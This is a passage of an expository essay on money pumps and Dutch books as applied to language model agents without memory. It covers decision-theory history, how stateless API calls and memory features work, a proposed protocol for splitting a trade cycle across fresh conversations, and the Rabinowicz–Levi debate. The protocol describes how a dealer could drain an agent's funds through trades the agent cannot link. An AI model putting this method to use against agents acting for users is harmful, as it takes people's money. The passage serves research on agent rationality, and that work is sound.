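# Money pumps run across separate conversations with language model agents that have no memory

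## Money pumps, Dutch books and models that start afresh

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent on its own, that leaves the agent with the goods it started with and less money. Decision theorists have used the idea since the 1950s to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational. It also applies to language model agents, software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions. Many of these agents start every conversation with no record of earlier ones, so they cannot detect when a trade completes a cycle that began in a previous conversation.

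Suppose a collector who owns camera B lets such an agent swap cameras with a dealer. In one long conversation, the dealer offers camera A in exchange for B and $1, then C in exchange for A and $1, then B in exchange for C and $1. The first two trades are still in the conversation when the third offer arrives, so the agent works out that it would be paying to get back the camera it started with, and refuses. A week later, when the collector has B again, the dealer makes the same three offers in three new conversations. Each time, the agent sees one camera in hand, another on offer and a fee of $1, and accepts. The collector ends up with camera B and $3 less.

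This case is an illustration, not an experimental result. The first run is a single-conversation money pump, and the second is a cross-conversation money pump, in which each trade takes place in a new conversation.

### A pump with three goods and a $1 fee

The pump needs an agent with cyclic preferences, meaning one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Rules that look sensible can produce such preferences. Suppose an agent choosing between two cameras prefers whichever is better on at least two of three points. From best to worst, the cameras rank A, B, C on picture quality; B, C, A on weight; and C, A, B on battery life. Camera A then beats B on picture quality and battery life, B beats C on picture quality and weight, and C beats A on weight and battery life. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) cites a 1954 example with this structure. It also describes a coffee drinker who cannot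 taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes less sugar whenever the taste is the same. The drinker can, however, taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

With $100 in hand at the start, the camera trades run as follows.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Preference that makes the trade acceptable | Holdings afterwards |
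|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | B and $100 |
| 1 | B and $1 | A | A over B | A and $99 |
| 2 | A and $1 | C | C over A | C and $98 |
| 3 | C and $1 | B | B over C | B and $97 |

"Holdings" here means the goods and money the agent has at that moment. Nothing about the cameras has changed by the end of a round, and the dealer can start again. If the agent's preferences stay the same as its money runs down, it will lose $99 of its $100 in 33 rounds.

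Each preference has to be strong enough that the agent will pay the fee to trade. It must prefer A with $99 to B with $100, C with $98 to A with $99, and B with $97 to C with $98. Yet it also prefers B with $100 to B with $97, as anyone who cares about money would.

If a dollar is too much, the dealer can ask for less. Gustafsson defends the principle that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get the thing they prefer. His version of the pump has a fee only on the last trade, which is enough for a sure loss. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* questions the principle, because a payment small enough for a very slight preference may not exist. The dealer could instead charge $1 with some low probability, but there may be no physical way to produce a probability that low. This doubt matters for very slight preferences,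 and much less for an agent that would readily pay a dollar.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the oldest version of the money pump story in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the pay, prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that for the prestige, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean collects $20 at each switch, and the candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had exploitation in mind. He thinks they wanted to show that the candidate would regret any choice among the three contracts. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" in 1965.

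Gustafsson and others use the money pump as an argument about rationality. If an agent's preferences lead it to pay for what it could have kept for free, they argue, something is wrong with those preferences. The simple pump above, though, works only on an agent that decides on each offer without considering earlier or later ones.

The example assumes the cycle and is not evidence that such cycles are typical of language models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models had to state investment choices in a single token (a word or piece of a word). Their choices were highly transitive, meaning that a model that chose A over B and B over C usually also chose A over C. It is still unknown whether this holds when models reason at length before choosing, or when the choice has nothing to do with investment.

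*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) tested for preference cycles by describing a problem with several kinds of resource and asking a model which of two units it would rather have, until every pair had an answer. If each answer is drawn as an arrow from one resource to another, any closed loop is a preference cycle. The researchers then showed the model one of its own cycles and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove it.

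### Dutch books

A Dutch book is the probability counterpart of a money pump. It is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. For example, an agent might give rain tomorrow a probability of 60 percent and no rain also 60 percent. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. If it buys both, it pays $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1.

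The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities stated for a finite collection of events are consistent with the laws of probability if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to test models' forecasts. They send each question to an independent session, because in practice different questions often come from different users in separate conversations. In the rain example, one session would contain only the question about rain and another only the question about dry weather, so neither would show that the two answers add up to 120 percent.

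### What a model keeps between calls

A model draws on two sources when it answers a program's request. One is its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced, which hold its general knowledge and any leanings it has towards one kind of camera or another. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls this built-in knowledge "parametric memory". Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so a conversation on Monday doesn't affect the model that answers on Tuesday.

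The other source is the context, which is all the text a model can read when it produces an answer, including the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The context usually begins with fixed instructions from the developer, for example that the agent trades cameras for a collector and may spend up to $100. The developer's software sends these instructions at the start of every conversation. Two fresh conversations with the same agent therefore share the weights and the instructions, but neither contains anything that happened in the other.

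A stateless call is a request that carries nothing over from earlier requests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for the company's Claude models, so developers must send the full conversation history with each request. Even a single long conversation is therefore a series of separate calls, which seems continuous because the software resends a growing transcript. Developers can also write the model's side of that transcript themselves, so a request can include replies the model never produced.

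In the camera case, then, the model may be the same at every step of both runs, and the runs differ only in the text it receives. The third request in the long conversation contains all three offers and both earlier acceptances. The third request in the second run contains the instructions, the current holdings and one offer.

Both companies also offer to store conversations so that developers do not have to resend them. OpenAI lets a developer link a new request to an earlier one, but it still bills all the earlier text as input. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, in which a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. With either service, a new conversation starts blank unless the developer links it to an old one. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, agents that run on Anthropic's own servers also start each session with a fresh context by default, and whatever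 state they built up is gone when the session ends.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language model agents differ from what people normally mean by an agent, because a model has no access to the commitments or preferences it expressed before unless someone puts the earlier text back into its input. A human trader who has forgotten last week's deal has at least existed continuously since then. Perrier and Bennett doubt that an observer could tell whether two answers come from the same agent when that agent consists only of repeated calls to a model.

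### Why the same question can get different answers

Sampling, as well as forgetting, can make a language model's answers inconsistent with each other. The model produces a score for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives sampling as the ordinary reason why ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question.

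A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the top-scoring token. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that "accept" has a score of 2 and "refuse" a score of 0, and that T is the temperature. Then

probability of accepting = e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + 1).

At a temperature of 1 this comes to about 88 percent, at 0.5 about 98 percent, and at 2 about 73 percent. If all three offers in a pump had these scores at a temperature of 1, the agent would accept all three in about 68 percent of runs. Economists know the formula as the logit model of choice, which Daniel McFadden set out in the 1970s. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats the scores as a measure of how much the model values each option.

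Sampling can also produce what looks like a cycle in an agent that has no cyclic preferences. An agent that is indifferent among A, B and C might answer each of the three pairwise questions as if by a coin toss. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles, so a researcher who asks each question once will find a cycle a quarter of the time. Asking each question many times distinguishes a settled preference from a chance result.

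Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software always take the highest-scoring token. In theory this removes the randomness, but Thinking Machines reports that commercial services can still give different answers at that setting. Some providers don't let users change the temperature. Andrews and Sarkar set it to 1 for the models that accepted the setting and left it alone for the others.

### How products add memory

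Developers have good commercial reasons to want agents that remember. *Build agents that remember your users* (Bhat, 2026) describes a shopping assistant that learns a customer's size, budget and unwanted materials, then forgets them all by the next visit. The usual remedy is to add text about earlier conversations to the new context, without changing the model.

That text may consist of stored notes. Anthropic lets developers attach documents to an agent's sessions, and the agent reads and edits them like ordinary files. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also used notes in its trading experiments, because standard model calls are stateless. Each trader wrote a note at the end of a period and found it in its instructions at the start of the next. After three practice rounds, the traders also wrote themselves a set of rules for the real market.

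ChatGPT's memory also began with notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, saved memories came first, in April 2024, and mostly recorded what users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats to build a summary of the user, and in 2026 it replaced this process with a more capable version. Such summaries can include details that nobody asked the system to save.

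In retrieval, the software searches old conversations when they seem relevant and copies what it finds into the new one. Claude can do this on request, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and it also saves notes by topic during a chat.

All of these methods are selective. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that memory does not keep every detail of every conversation, and temporary chats create no memories. Claude's incognito chats also leave nothing for later conversations. A memory system may therefore carry over the collector's taste in cameras but drop the fact that the agent paid $1 for a camera last Tuesday.

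The camera case assumes that the cross-conversation pump succeeds. Do such pumps work on real models, which may have few cycles to exploit? If they do, does memory stop them, and what would the agent need to remember? The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises the suspicion that the classic argument was always about forgetful agents. It is also unclear who was exploitable. It could be the one model that gave all three answers, or there may have been three short-lived agents, each of which had reason to like the trade it made.

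## How a trade cycle is split across conversations

A researcher testing a cross-conversation money pump on a real model has to link three trades while showing the model only one at a time. The specification below uses the earlier camera trades (B for A, A for C, then C for B, at $1 each). Parts of the design match published protocols for testing models and people, but the design as a whole is a proposal, and its figures are worked examples, not results.

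1. Find candidate cycles. Ask the model, in separate stateless calls, which of two cameras it would rather have. Cover every pair, in both orders, many times.
2. Set a fee that the agent will pay on each trade.
3. Start a ledger outside the model, with the agent's holdings (camera B and $100) and the next offer (camera A for B and $1).
4. Open a fresh context, state the current holdings and make one offer.
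5. Enter the answer in the ledger. After an acceptance, update the holdings and move on to the next offer. After a refusal, leave the holdings alone and either end the run or make the same offer in another fresh context. Choose between these two rules before the experiment starts.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the agent has camera B again or the run reaches its limit.

### Finding a cycle worth testing

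Pairwise questions are a common way to test transitivity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models about every pair within each set of three options and scored the share of sets with transitive answers. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* used cards from the game Dominion as options, six at a time.

Three goods are easier to start with, because the number of possible loops grows very quickly. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives the number for n items as

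sum, for j from 2 to n, of C(n, j) × (j − 1)!

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j items out of n. This comes to 5 loops for three items and about 1.1 million for ten. Pairwise answers do not require a search through all of them. If every pair has a clear winner, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Take a cycle of four, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If it also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, then A, C and D do. A researcher with ten cameras therefore has 45 pairs to ask about and 120 sets of three to check.

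Asking about each pair once is not enough, since an indifferent model would show cycles by chance in about 30 of the 120 sets. Even with 20 answers per pair, a measured preference of 60 percent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the model could easily be indifferent. With 100 answers, the standard error is about 5 points. The researcher should also use new answers for the trades, since some of the sets that looked most cyclic in the first round will have looked that way by chance.

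Models can also favour an option because of its place in the list. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models as judges of paired summaries. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries changed the verdict in 24 percent of pairs for the most consistent model and 53 percent for the least consistent. When the judges could also answer "equal", the study counted four outcomes separately: the same winner in both orders, a tie in both, a tie in only one, and a different winner in each. The same categories would work for cameras, and only pairs with the same winner in both orders should become steps in a pump. *Sparks of Rationality* similarly treats answers that depend on order as a failure to have a preference, not as intransitivity.

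A trade cycle works better when each step relies on a strong preference rather than a slight one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that moving an option within a list could change how much a model valued it, but that this change showed in the model's choices only when it was nearly indifferent between the options.

A model that names A as the better camera might still refuse to pay for the swap, so the researcher should test the fee separately by making the same offer at no charge and at $1. If acceptance stays at about 90 percent, the fee is small enough. If it drops to 50 percent, the fee is changing the decision, and the dealer should charge less. Charging an equal fee on every trade makes the steps easier to compare than charging Gustafsson's single fee at the end. With a single fee, the last offer would differ from the other two in price as well as in position.

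### What the model sees and what the program remembers

For the third trade, the request could read: "You trade cameras for a collector. You have camera C and $98. A dealer offers you camera B in exchange for camera C and $1. Reply 'accept' or 'refuse'." A short description of the two cameras would follow, in the same words every time. This gives the model enough information to judge the trade without showing how the agent came to own camera C.

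An agent can infer earlier trades from small details, such as a heading that reads "offer 3 of 3" or a starting budget in the instructions. If it reads "your budget was $100" next to "you have $98", it can work out that $2 is gone. The request should also leave out the third camera. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, adding a clearly worse third asset to a menu could shift the strength of a model's preference between two others that had not changed. The letters A, B and C might suggest a ranking, so neutral product names, shuffled between runs, are safer. Any memory feature has to be turned off.

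The request leaves out other offers, but it should not contain false information about them. A promise that no other dealer will ever call would be untrue and would also change the decision.

Everything else stays fixed from one conversation to the next. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. Andrews and Sarkar did this in their test of probabilities, using the same instruction in every session to make the model a forecaster. In the camera test, the agent should work for the same collector throughout, with either the same stated tastes or no stated tastes.

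The model version, the reasoning setting and the route of access also have to stay the same. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave models 18 dilemmas with two lettered answers and checked whether they kept choosing the same letter after the answers were swapped. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 61 percent of the dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription client, on 39 percent through the developer interface, and on 22 percent with reasoning switched on. A pump that started in one of these settings and finished in another would mix the effect of changing settings with the effect of forgetting.

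The program that runs the market, rather than the model, records the holdings, the step number and the condition in a ledger, and it uses the ledger to write each new request. The model replies with one word, which the program checks before it moves any goods or money. The dealer's lines should come from a fixed script. If a second language model wrote them, its sales talk might vary, and the researcher could not tell whether the first model traded because of its preferences or because it was persuaded.

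Experimenters have used a similar separation with people. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, asked 98 students to choose between health states that differed in the risk of immediate death, years of life and days with migraine. Two sets of three options gave six choices. The students got three choices in a booklet at the start of class and the other three in a second booklet at the end, which prevented them from checking their answers for consistency. They could still remember the first booklet, whereas a model in a fresh context has no memory of its earlier choices.

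### Comparison conditions

A completed cycle can have several causes, so the researcher needs other runs to compare it with. The table shows what the model would read at the third offer in each condition.

| Condition | Text in the context at the third offer |
|---|---|
| One conversation | Instructions, the first two offers and acceptances, holdings of C and $98, the offer of B |
| Fresh contexts, holdings only | Instructions, holdings of C and $98, the offer of B |
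| Fresh contexts with a trade record | Instructions, a list of the two past trades, holdings of C and $98, the offer of B |
| Reverse cycle, fresh contexts | Instructions, holdings of A and $98, the offer of B |
| Obvious ranking, fresh contexts | Instructions, holdings of a broken camera and $98, the offer of a scratched one |

The natural comparison is between one conversation and fresh contexts that state only the model's current holdings. At the first offer, the model receives the same text in both conditions, so the acceptance rates should match apart from sampling variation. If they don't, the program probably has a fault. At the third offer, the rates may differ because the model in the long conversation can see that it is buying back its first camera. The researcher should start a third of the runs with each camera so that every trade comes last equally often. This separates the effect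 of seeing the loop from the appeal of a particular trade.

The long conversation also has more text, and having already accepted two trades may make the model more likely to accept a third. A trade record gives the model the facts about past trades without the transcript. If the model refuses the closing trade about as often with the record as in the long conversation, knowledge of the past trades is probably enough to explain the refusals. Giving the model a list of two unrelated purchases, such as lenses, would show whether any list makes it more cautious.

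In the reverse cycle, the dealer offers C for B, then A for C, then B for A. An agent with the cyclic preferences assumed here would dislike all three trades. A model that tends to agree to whatever a dealer proposes would complete the cycle in either direction. Without the reverse runs, a researcher could easily mistake agreeableness for a preference.

The last condition uses goods that are easy to rank: a new camera, a scratched one and a broken one. The agent starts with the scratched camera, and the dealer offers the new one, then the broken one, then the scratched one again. To complete the cycle, the agent has to pay $1 to swap the new camera for the broken one. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* includes a similar check, with 100 questions for each of four pairs of Dominion cards in which one card is strictly better, such as Gold over Silver. The models in *The Innate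 Economic Preferences of Language Models* rejected options that were plainly worse. If a current model fails here, the most likely causes are a confusing request or a mistake in how the program reads the answers.

Order and wording should vary within every condition. Half of the requests can list "accept" before "refuse" and half the reverse, and the camera the agent holds can come before or after the one on offer. The question should also have several phrasings, some asking whether the agent will trade and others whether it will keep what it has. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* used three phrasings, each in a positive and a negative form, to ask models whether they wanted to keep a preference cycle. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding details irrelevant to the forecast could increase incoherence by an order of magnitude.

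The results for each order have to be kept separate, because averaging them can hide the bias toward a position or label that it was meant to remove. On one dilemma, Won and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 draws with the options in one order and in all 20 with them reversed. Averaged over both orders, it chose each option 50 percent of the time, as a model with no preference would. In the camera test, a model that always chose the first word would accept every trade in one half of the requests and none in the other.

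Pooling can also make answers look more orderly than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose the worse of two moral violations. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging over the orders and the sets of questions gave four of the five models an orderly ranking that matched none of the individual sets. Pooling can also do the opposite and create a cycle that no single wording produced. If three wordings produced the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the pooled answers would favour A over B, B over C and C over A by two to one each.

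### Asking again after a refusal

In a long conversation a refusal stays in the context. In fresh contexts it disappears, and the dealer can make the same offer again as if for the first time. If the agent accepts with probability p each time, the chance that the first acceptance comes on offer number k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and the average number of offers is 1/p. For a cycle of three trades the average number of conversations is

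1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃.

This assumes that the fee is too small to change p and that the draws are independent. At a temperature of 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the dealer gains little by asking again unless the wording changes.

An agent that accepts each trade with probability 0.6 closes the cycle in 3/0.6 = 5 conversations on average. In the reverse direction, it accepts each trade with probability 0.4 and takes 3/0.4 = 7.5 conversations on average. An agent without cyclic preferences can also complete the cycle by making mistakes. Suppose it ranks the cameras A, B, C from best to worst and makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time. It accepts A for B with probability 0.9, C for A with probability 0.1, and B for C with probability 0.9, so closing the cycle takes an average of 1/0.9 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.9, or about 12.2 conversations.

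In all three cases the collector loses $3 per completed cycle. The loss alone does not show that an agent has cyclic preferences, because a patient dealer can also keep taking money from an agent that has a sensible ranking but makes a mistake one time in ten. This just takes longer. The collector loses 60 cents per conversation in the first case, 40 cents in the second and about 25 cents in the third.

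If the dealer can make only one offer per step, the run ends at the first refusal, and the chance of completing the cycle is the product of the three acceptance rates. The table compares five kinds of agent with and without this limit.

| Agent | Acceptance at the three steps | Conversations per cycle, repeats allowed (reverse) | Cycles closed, one offer per step (reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cyclic leaning | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 5 (7.5) | 21.6% (6.4%) |
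| Strong cyclic leaning | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.3 (30) | 72.9% (0.1%) |
| Ranking A, B, C with 10% errors | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 12.2 (21.1) | 8.1% (0.9%) |
| Coin toss | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 (6) | 12.5% (12.5%) |
| Accepts 90% of all offers | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.3 (3.3) | 72.9% (72.9%) |

The reverse runs identify the last two agents, which do equally badly in both directions. The limit on offers lowers the figure for the agent with a fixed ranking to 8.1 percent, well below that of the strong cyclic agent, but the agent that chooses by coin toss still reaches 12.5 percent.

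A difference between the two directions is not proof of cyclic preferences either. The agent with the fixed ranking also shows one, because its forward cycle contains two improvements and one step down, while its reverse cycle contains one improvement and two steps down. Schmidt and Stolpe raise the same problem with earlier experiments on people, in which economists took a significant difference in how often the two possible cycles occurred as a sign of real intransitivity. In one of those experiments, 10 of 90 subjects produced one cycle and 3 produced the other. But subjects whose answers were transitive and one error away from the more common cycle outnumbered those one error away from the rarer cycle by more than three to one. Random errors alone would have produced such a difference.

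Schmidt and Stolpe dealt with this by changing some of the health states after a pretest with 40 students. They wanted the two groups of transitive answers to be about the same size, in which case errors should produce both cycles about equally often. In the main test, the two cycles occurred 5 times and 1 time in one series, and 6 times and 2 times in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant. A researcher could adjust the camera descriptions in the same way before running any trades.

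### Telling a cycle from a noisy ranking

Acceptance rates at the individual steps are more informative than the number of completed cycles. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, describe two ways choices can vary without any cyclic preference behind them. One is a fixed ranking with errors, where the chance of an error is never more than half. Under this model, someone who chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time must also choose x over z at least half the time. The weak cyclic agent fails this test because it chooses A over B and B over C 60 percent of the time each, but A over C only 40 percent of the time.

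The other possibility is a ranking that changes from one answer to the next, with no errors. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tests for this with the triangle inequality,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

which has to hold for every set of three options. With up to five options, choices that satisfy it everywhere can always come from some mixture of rankings. The weak cyclic agent passes, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. It could therefore be an agent that has a sensible ranking on every occasion, but not always the same one.

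For the camera pump, the inequality limits the sum of the three acceptance rates to 2, because under any strict ranking at least one of the three trades is for a lower-ranked item. If the rates are equal, each can be at most two-thirds. Three rates of 0.6 add up to 1.8, which is within this limit. The strong cyclic agent's rates add up to 2.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

Wasson and colleagues applied both tests to language models, along with a stricter version of the fixed-ranking test that requires at least 90 percent of the answers on each pair to follow the ranking. The choice of test can change the result. An index with no model of errors had classed 18 of 30 people as intransitive. When Brown and colleagues reanalysed the data, they assigned only seven people to models that allow intransitive preferences and left nine unclassified for lack of evidence.

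### What to report

The share of cycles closed is the fraction of all runs started that return to the starting camera. It means little without the limit on offers per step, because an agent with any chance of accepting each trade will eventually close every cycle if the dealer can keep asking. The share with one offer per step is the better main figure, with results for repeated offers beside it.

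Money lost per conversation is the total fees from closed cycles divided by the number of conversations, including those that ended in a refusal. The weak cyclic agent loses 60 cents per conversation when offers can be repeated and 33 cents when each step allows only one offer. Fees from unfinished runs belong in a separate column, because an agent that stops with camera A and $99 has paid for a camera it prefers to the one it had.

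Dollar amounts depend on the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no result, because a bettor can make the sure loss as large as they like by multiplying all the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar instead report the profit per unit staked. The equivalent for a money pump is to divide the profit by the fee, so that 60 cents at a $1 fee and $6 at a $10 fee count as the same result, provided the higher fee doesn't change the acceptance rates.

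A researcher who tests many cycles also has to specify how to combine the losses. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, measure the total that a trader could extract from a consumer's whole record of purchases. They contrast this with earlier measures based on the average or maximum over individual trading cycles. An average can make one badly exploitable cycle look minor, and a maximum doesn't measure how common such cycles are.

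The gap between conditions is the share of cycles closed in fresh contexts minus the share closed in one conversation, with the same trades, fee and limit in both. If the dealer closes 70 of 100 cycles in fresh contexts and 10 of 100 in single conversations, the gap is 60 percentage points. Both shares should appear next to the gap, because a gap of zero could mean that the model refuses the closing trade in both settings or that it accepts the trade even with the whole history in view.

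## Why deciding one offer at a time makes exploitation possible

The camera dealer makes money because the agent decides on each swap without considering the other two. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that every Dutch book and money pump depends on the agent deciding separately like this. He considers an agent that reasons correctly and prefers being better off to being worse off, but breaks some rule about probabilities or preferences. A dealer can exploit this agent, he argues, only if it is "disunified", meaning that it decides on offers one by one instead of choosing among whole packages of them. He supports the claim with examples but does not say he has proved it conclusively.

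### A Dutch book made of three bets

Suppose an agent gives Red a 30 percent chance of winning a horse race and Blue a 30 percent chance, but gives only a 50 percent chance that one of them wins. Both horses cannot win, so the last figure should be 60 percent. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on each horse for 30 cents, which pays $1 if that horse wins. He also pays the agent 50 cents for a ticket that pays him $1 if either horse wins. Every price matches the agent's probabilities.

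The agent has now paid 60 cents and received 50, and it loses the 10-cent difference whichever horse wins. If Red or Blue wins, it collects $1 on one ticket and owes $1 on the ticket it sold. If another horse wins, nobody pays anything.

An agent that looked at the three tickets together would see that refusing all three leaves it 10 cents better off than taking all three, whatever happens. It might still take one or two. For example, selling the 50-cent ticket and buying neither of the others is a gamble but not a certain loss.

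The philosopher Brian Skyrms once suggested that anyone open to a Dutch book must be confused about logic, because they judge the same arrangement differently when it comes as three bets and when it comes as one. Rabinowicz disagrees because the value of a package need not equal the sum of its parts. For example, a knife and fork together are more useful than two knives. He does allow for a book with a single bet, in which someone pays more than $1 for a ticket that is certain to pay exactly $1, but that person either has not noticed that the ticket must pay or does not mind losing money.

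### Why foresight is not enough

An agent that knows the dealer's plan can avoid exploitation in the simple version of the camera pump, where the offers stop at the first refusal. It can use backward induction, which means predicting its last choice first and working back to the present. It would accept the third trade, because it prefers B with $97 to C with $98. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave it with B and $97, which it likes less than A and $99. So it makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid $1 for a camera it prefers.

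Rabinowicz responds by making the dealer more persistent. Suppose the dealer visits exactly three times, and the agent knows this. If the agent refuses an offer, the dealer repeats it on his next visit; otherwise he moves on to the next trade. The agent ends up with B and $100 if it never trades, A and $99 if it trades once, C and $98 if it trades twice, and B and $97 if it trades three times.

- On the third visit it will accept whatever the dealer offers, because it prefers each new camera to the one it has and no more visits will follow.
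- On the second visit, if it holds A, accepting leads to B with $97 and refusing leads to C with $98. It prefers B, so it accepts.
- On the second visit, if it still holds B, accepting leads to C with $98 and refusing leads to A with $99. It prefers C, so it accepts.
- On the first visit, accepting leads to B with $97 and refusing leads to C with $98. It accepts.

The agent foresees all of this and still pays $3 to get its own camera back.

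Skyrms had used the same tactic with bets. In an example that Rabinowicz takes from Christensen, restated here in terms of rain, an agent expects that its own judgement may slip. It thinks there is a one-in-five chance that tomorrow it will put the probability of rain on Sunday at 50 percent or less. It also thinks now that, if this happens, the correct probability will be 75 percent. Today a bookmaker sells the agent two tickets. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if tomorrow's estimate is that low. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if it rains on Sunday, with a refund if tomorrow's estimate is not that low. If the estimate is that low, he buys the second ticket back for $10, which the agent will then consider at least a fair price.

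The agent loses $1 whether or not tomorrow's figure is low. If it is not low, the agent loses $1 on the first ticket and gets its $15 back. If it is low, the agent gains $4 on the first ticket and loses $5 on the second. Refusing today's tickets would prevent this loss only if it kept the bookmaker away tomorrow. If he will come back regardless, and adds a few cents to each deal, then today's tickets are worth slightly more to the agent than they cost, whatever it does tomorrow.

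The weak point of the pump with three visits is that the agent has to trust that it would choose sensibly even at stages it could reach only by choosing badly. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this with a series of offers that ends whenever the agent makes the choice backward induction recommends. Gustafsson uses such a pump in his book. With the cameras, the agent holds B, and the dealer first asks for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, he offers C for B at no charge, and if it refuses that, A for B at no charge. The agent would accept A at the last step, so at the second step it would take C, which it prefers to A. At the first step it therefore pays the $1, because it prefers B with $99 to C with $100.

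A model that saw each of these offers alone in a fresh context would do better, because it would refuse to pay $1 for nothing, refuse to swap B for C, and then take A for free. This pump works only on an agent that looks ahead, whereas the ordinary three-trade pump works on one that doesn't. Dougherty gives another reply to the foresight response in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, based on one option being better than another whatever happens. According to Rabinowicz, Dougherty's pump works only against agents with cyclic preferences over packages of several goods, and only under further conditions.

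Gustafsson and Rabinowicz both require that the exploiter know no more than the agent, because losing money to someone better informed isn't necessarily irrational. A cross-conversation money pump does not meet this condition, because the dealer knows the whole series of offers and the model does not. The collector loses $3, but that loss alone does not show that the model is irrational in the sense Gustafsson and Rabinowicz mean.

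### Rabinowicz and Levi on what the argument shows

If exploitation requires separate decisions, an agent can avoid it either by making all its decisions together or by having preferences that can't be exploited. Rabinowicz therefore treats money pump arguments as conditional advice that agents should obey certain constraints on their preferences if they are going to make their decisions separately. The arguments do not show that cyclic preferences are irrational in themselves.

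He thinks the advice matters most when the offers come at different times. Someone looking at three bets on one table can easily consider them together. Considering a month of trades together is much harder, and a person may not be able to commit now to what they will do later.

The philosopher Isaac Levi held almost the opposite view. In 2002 he accepted the argument for bets offered at the same time, because the agent could have refused the whole set and been better off whatever happened. He rejected it for offers spread over time. When the first camera offer arrives, the agent can predict its later choices but can decide only on that offer, so refusing all three is never one of its options. Levi compared the agent's losses to a tax on cyclic preferences. He saw no general reason to change one's preferences to avoid a tax, and likened doing so to sour grapes.

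Rabinowicz replied in *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* and again in 2014. He considers an agent that could settle the whole series at the start but instead decides on each offer as it comes. This agent can refuse everything, just as someone offered three bets at once can, so he considers arguments based on a series of offers to be on a par with those based on simultaneous bets. Levi answered in 2006 that such an agent is irrational simply because it ignores options it has, whatever its preferences.

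Rabinowicz thinks that asks too much, because nearly every choice has more detailed versions that nobody considers. He suggests two weaker requirements. The options considered should cover every case, and if one of them is worse than some available alternative whatever happens, they should include at least one such alternative. "Accept this offer" and "refuse this offer" meet both requirements. Refusing all three offers is better than accepting all three, but it is not better in every case than accepting this one.

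Levi also objected more directly to cyclic preferences. Someone with such preferences who has to choose among A, B and C all at once will prefer another option to whichever one they pick. Rabinowicz thinks a person could still have a sensible way of choosing from all three, such as keeping the camera they have, even if their choices between pairs form a cycle.

Levi's description fits a stateless call well. The model cannot choose to refuse all three trades in any single call, and nothing it decides in one call binds it in the next. In his reply, Rabinowicz assumes an agent that could have settled the whole series in advance. The developer can do this, because an instruction such as "make no more than one trade a month" appears in every conversation. This leaves open whether the model and its instructions count as one agent.

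### Foresight, plans and refusing the last trade

An agent with cyclic preferences might try to protect itself in three ways.

| Escape | What the agent does | Memory of past trades | Advance knowledge of the offers | Is a rule fixed beforehand enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
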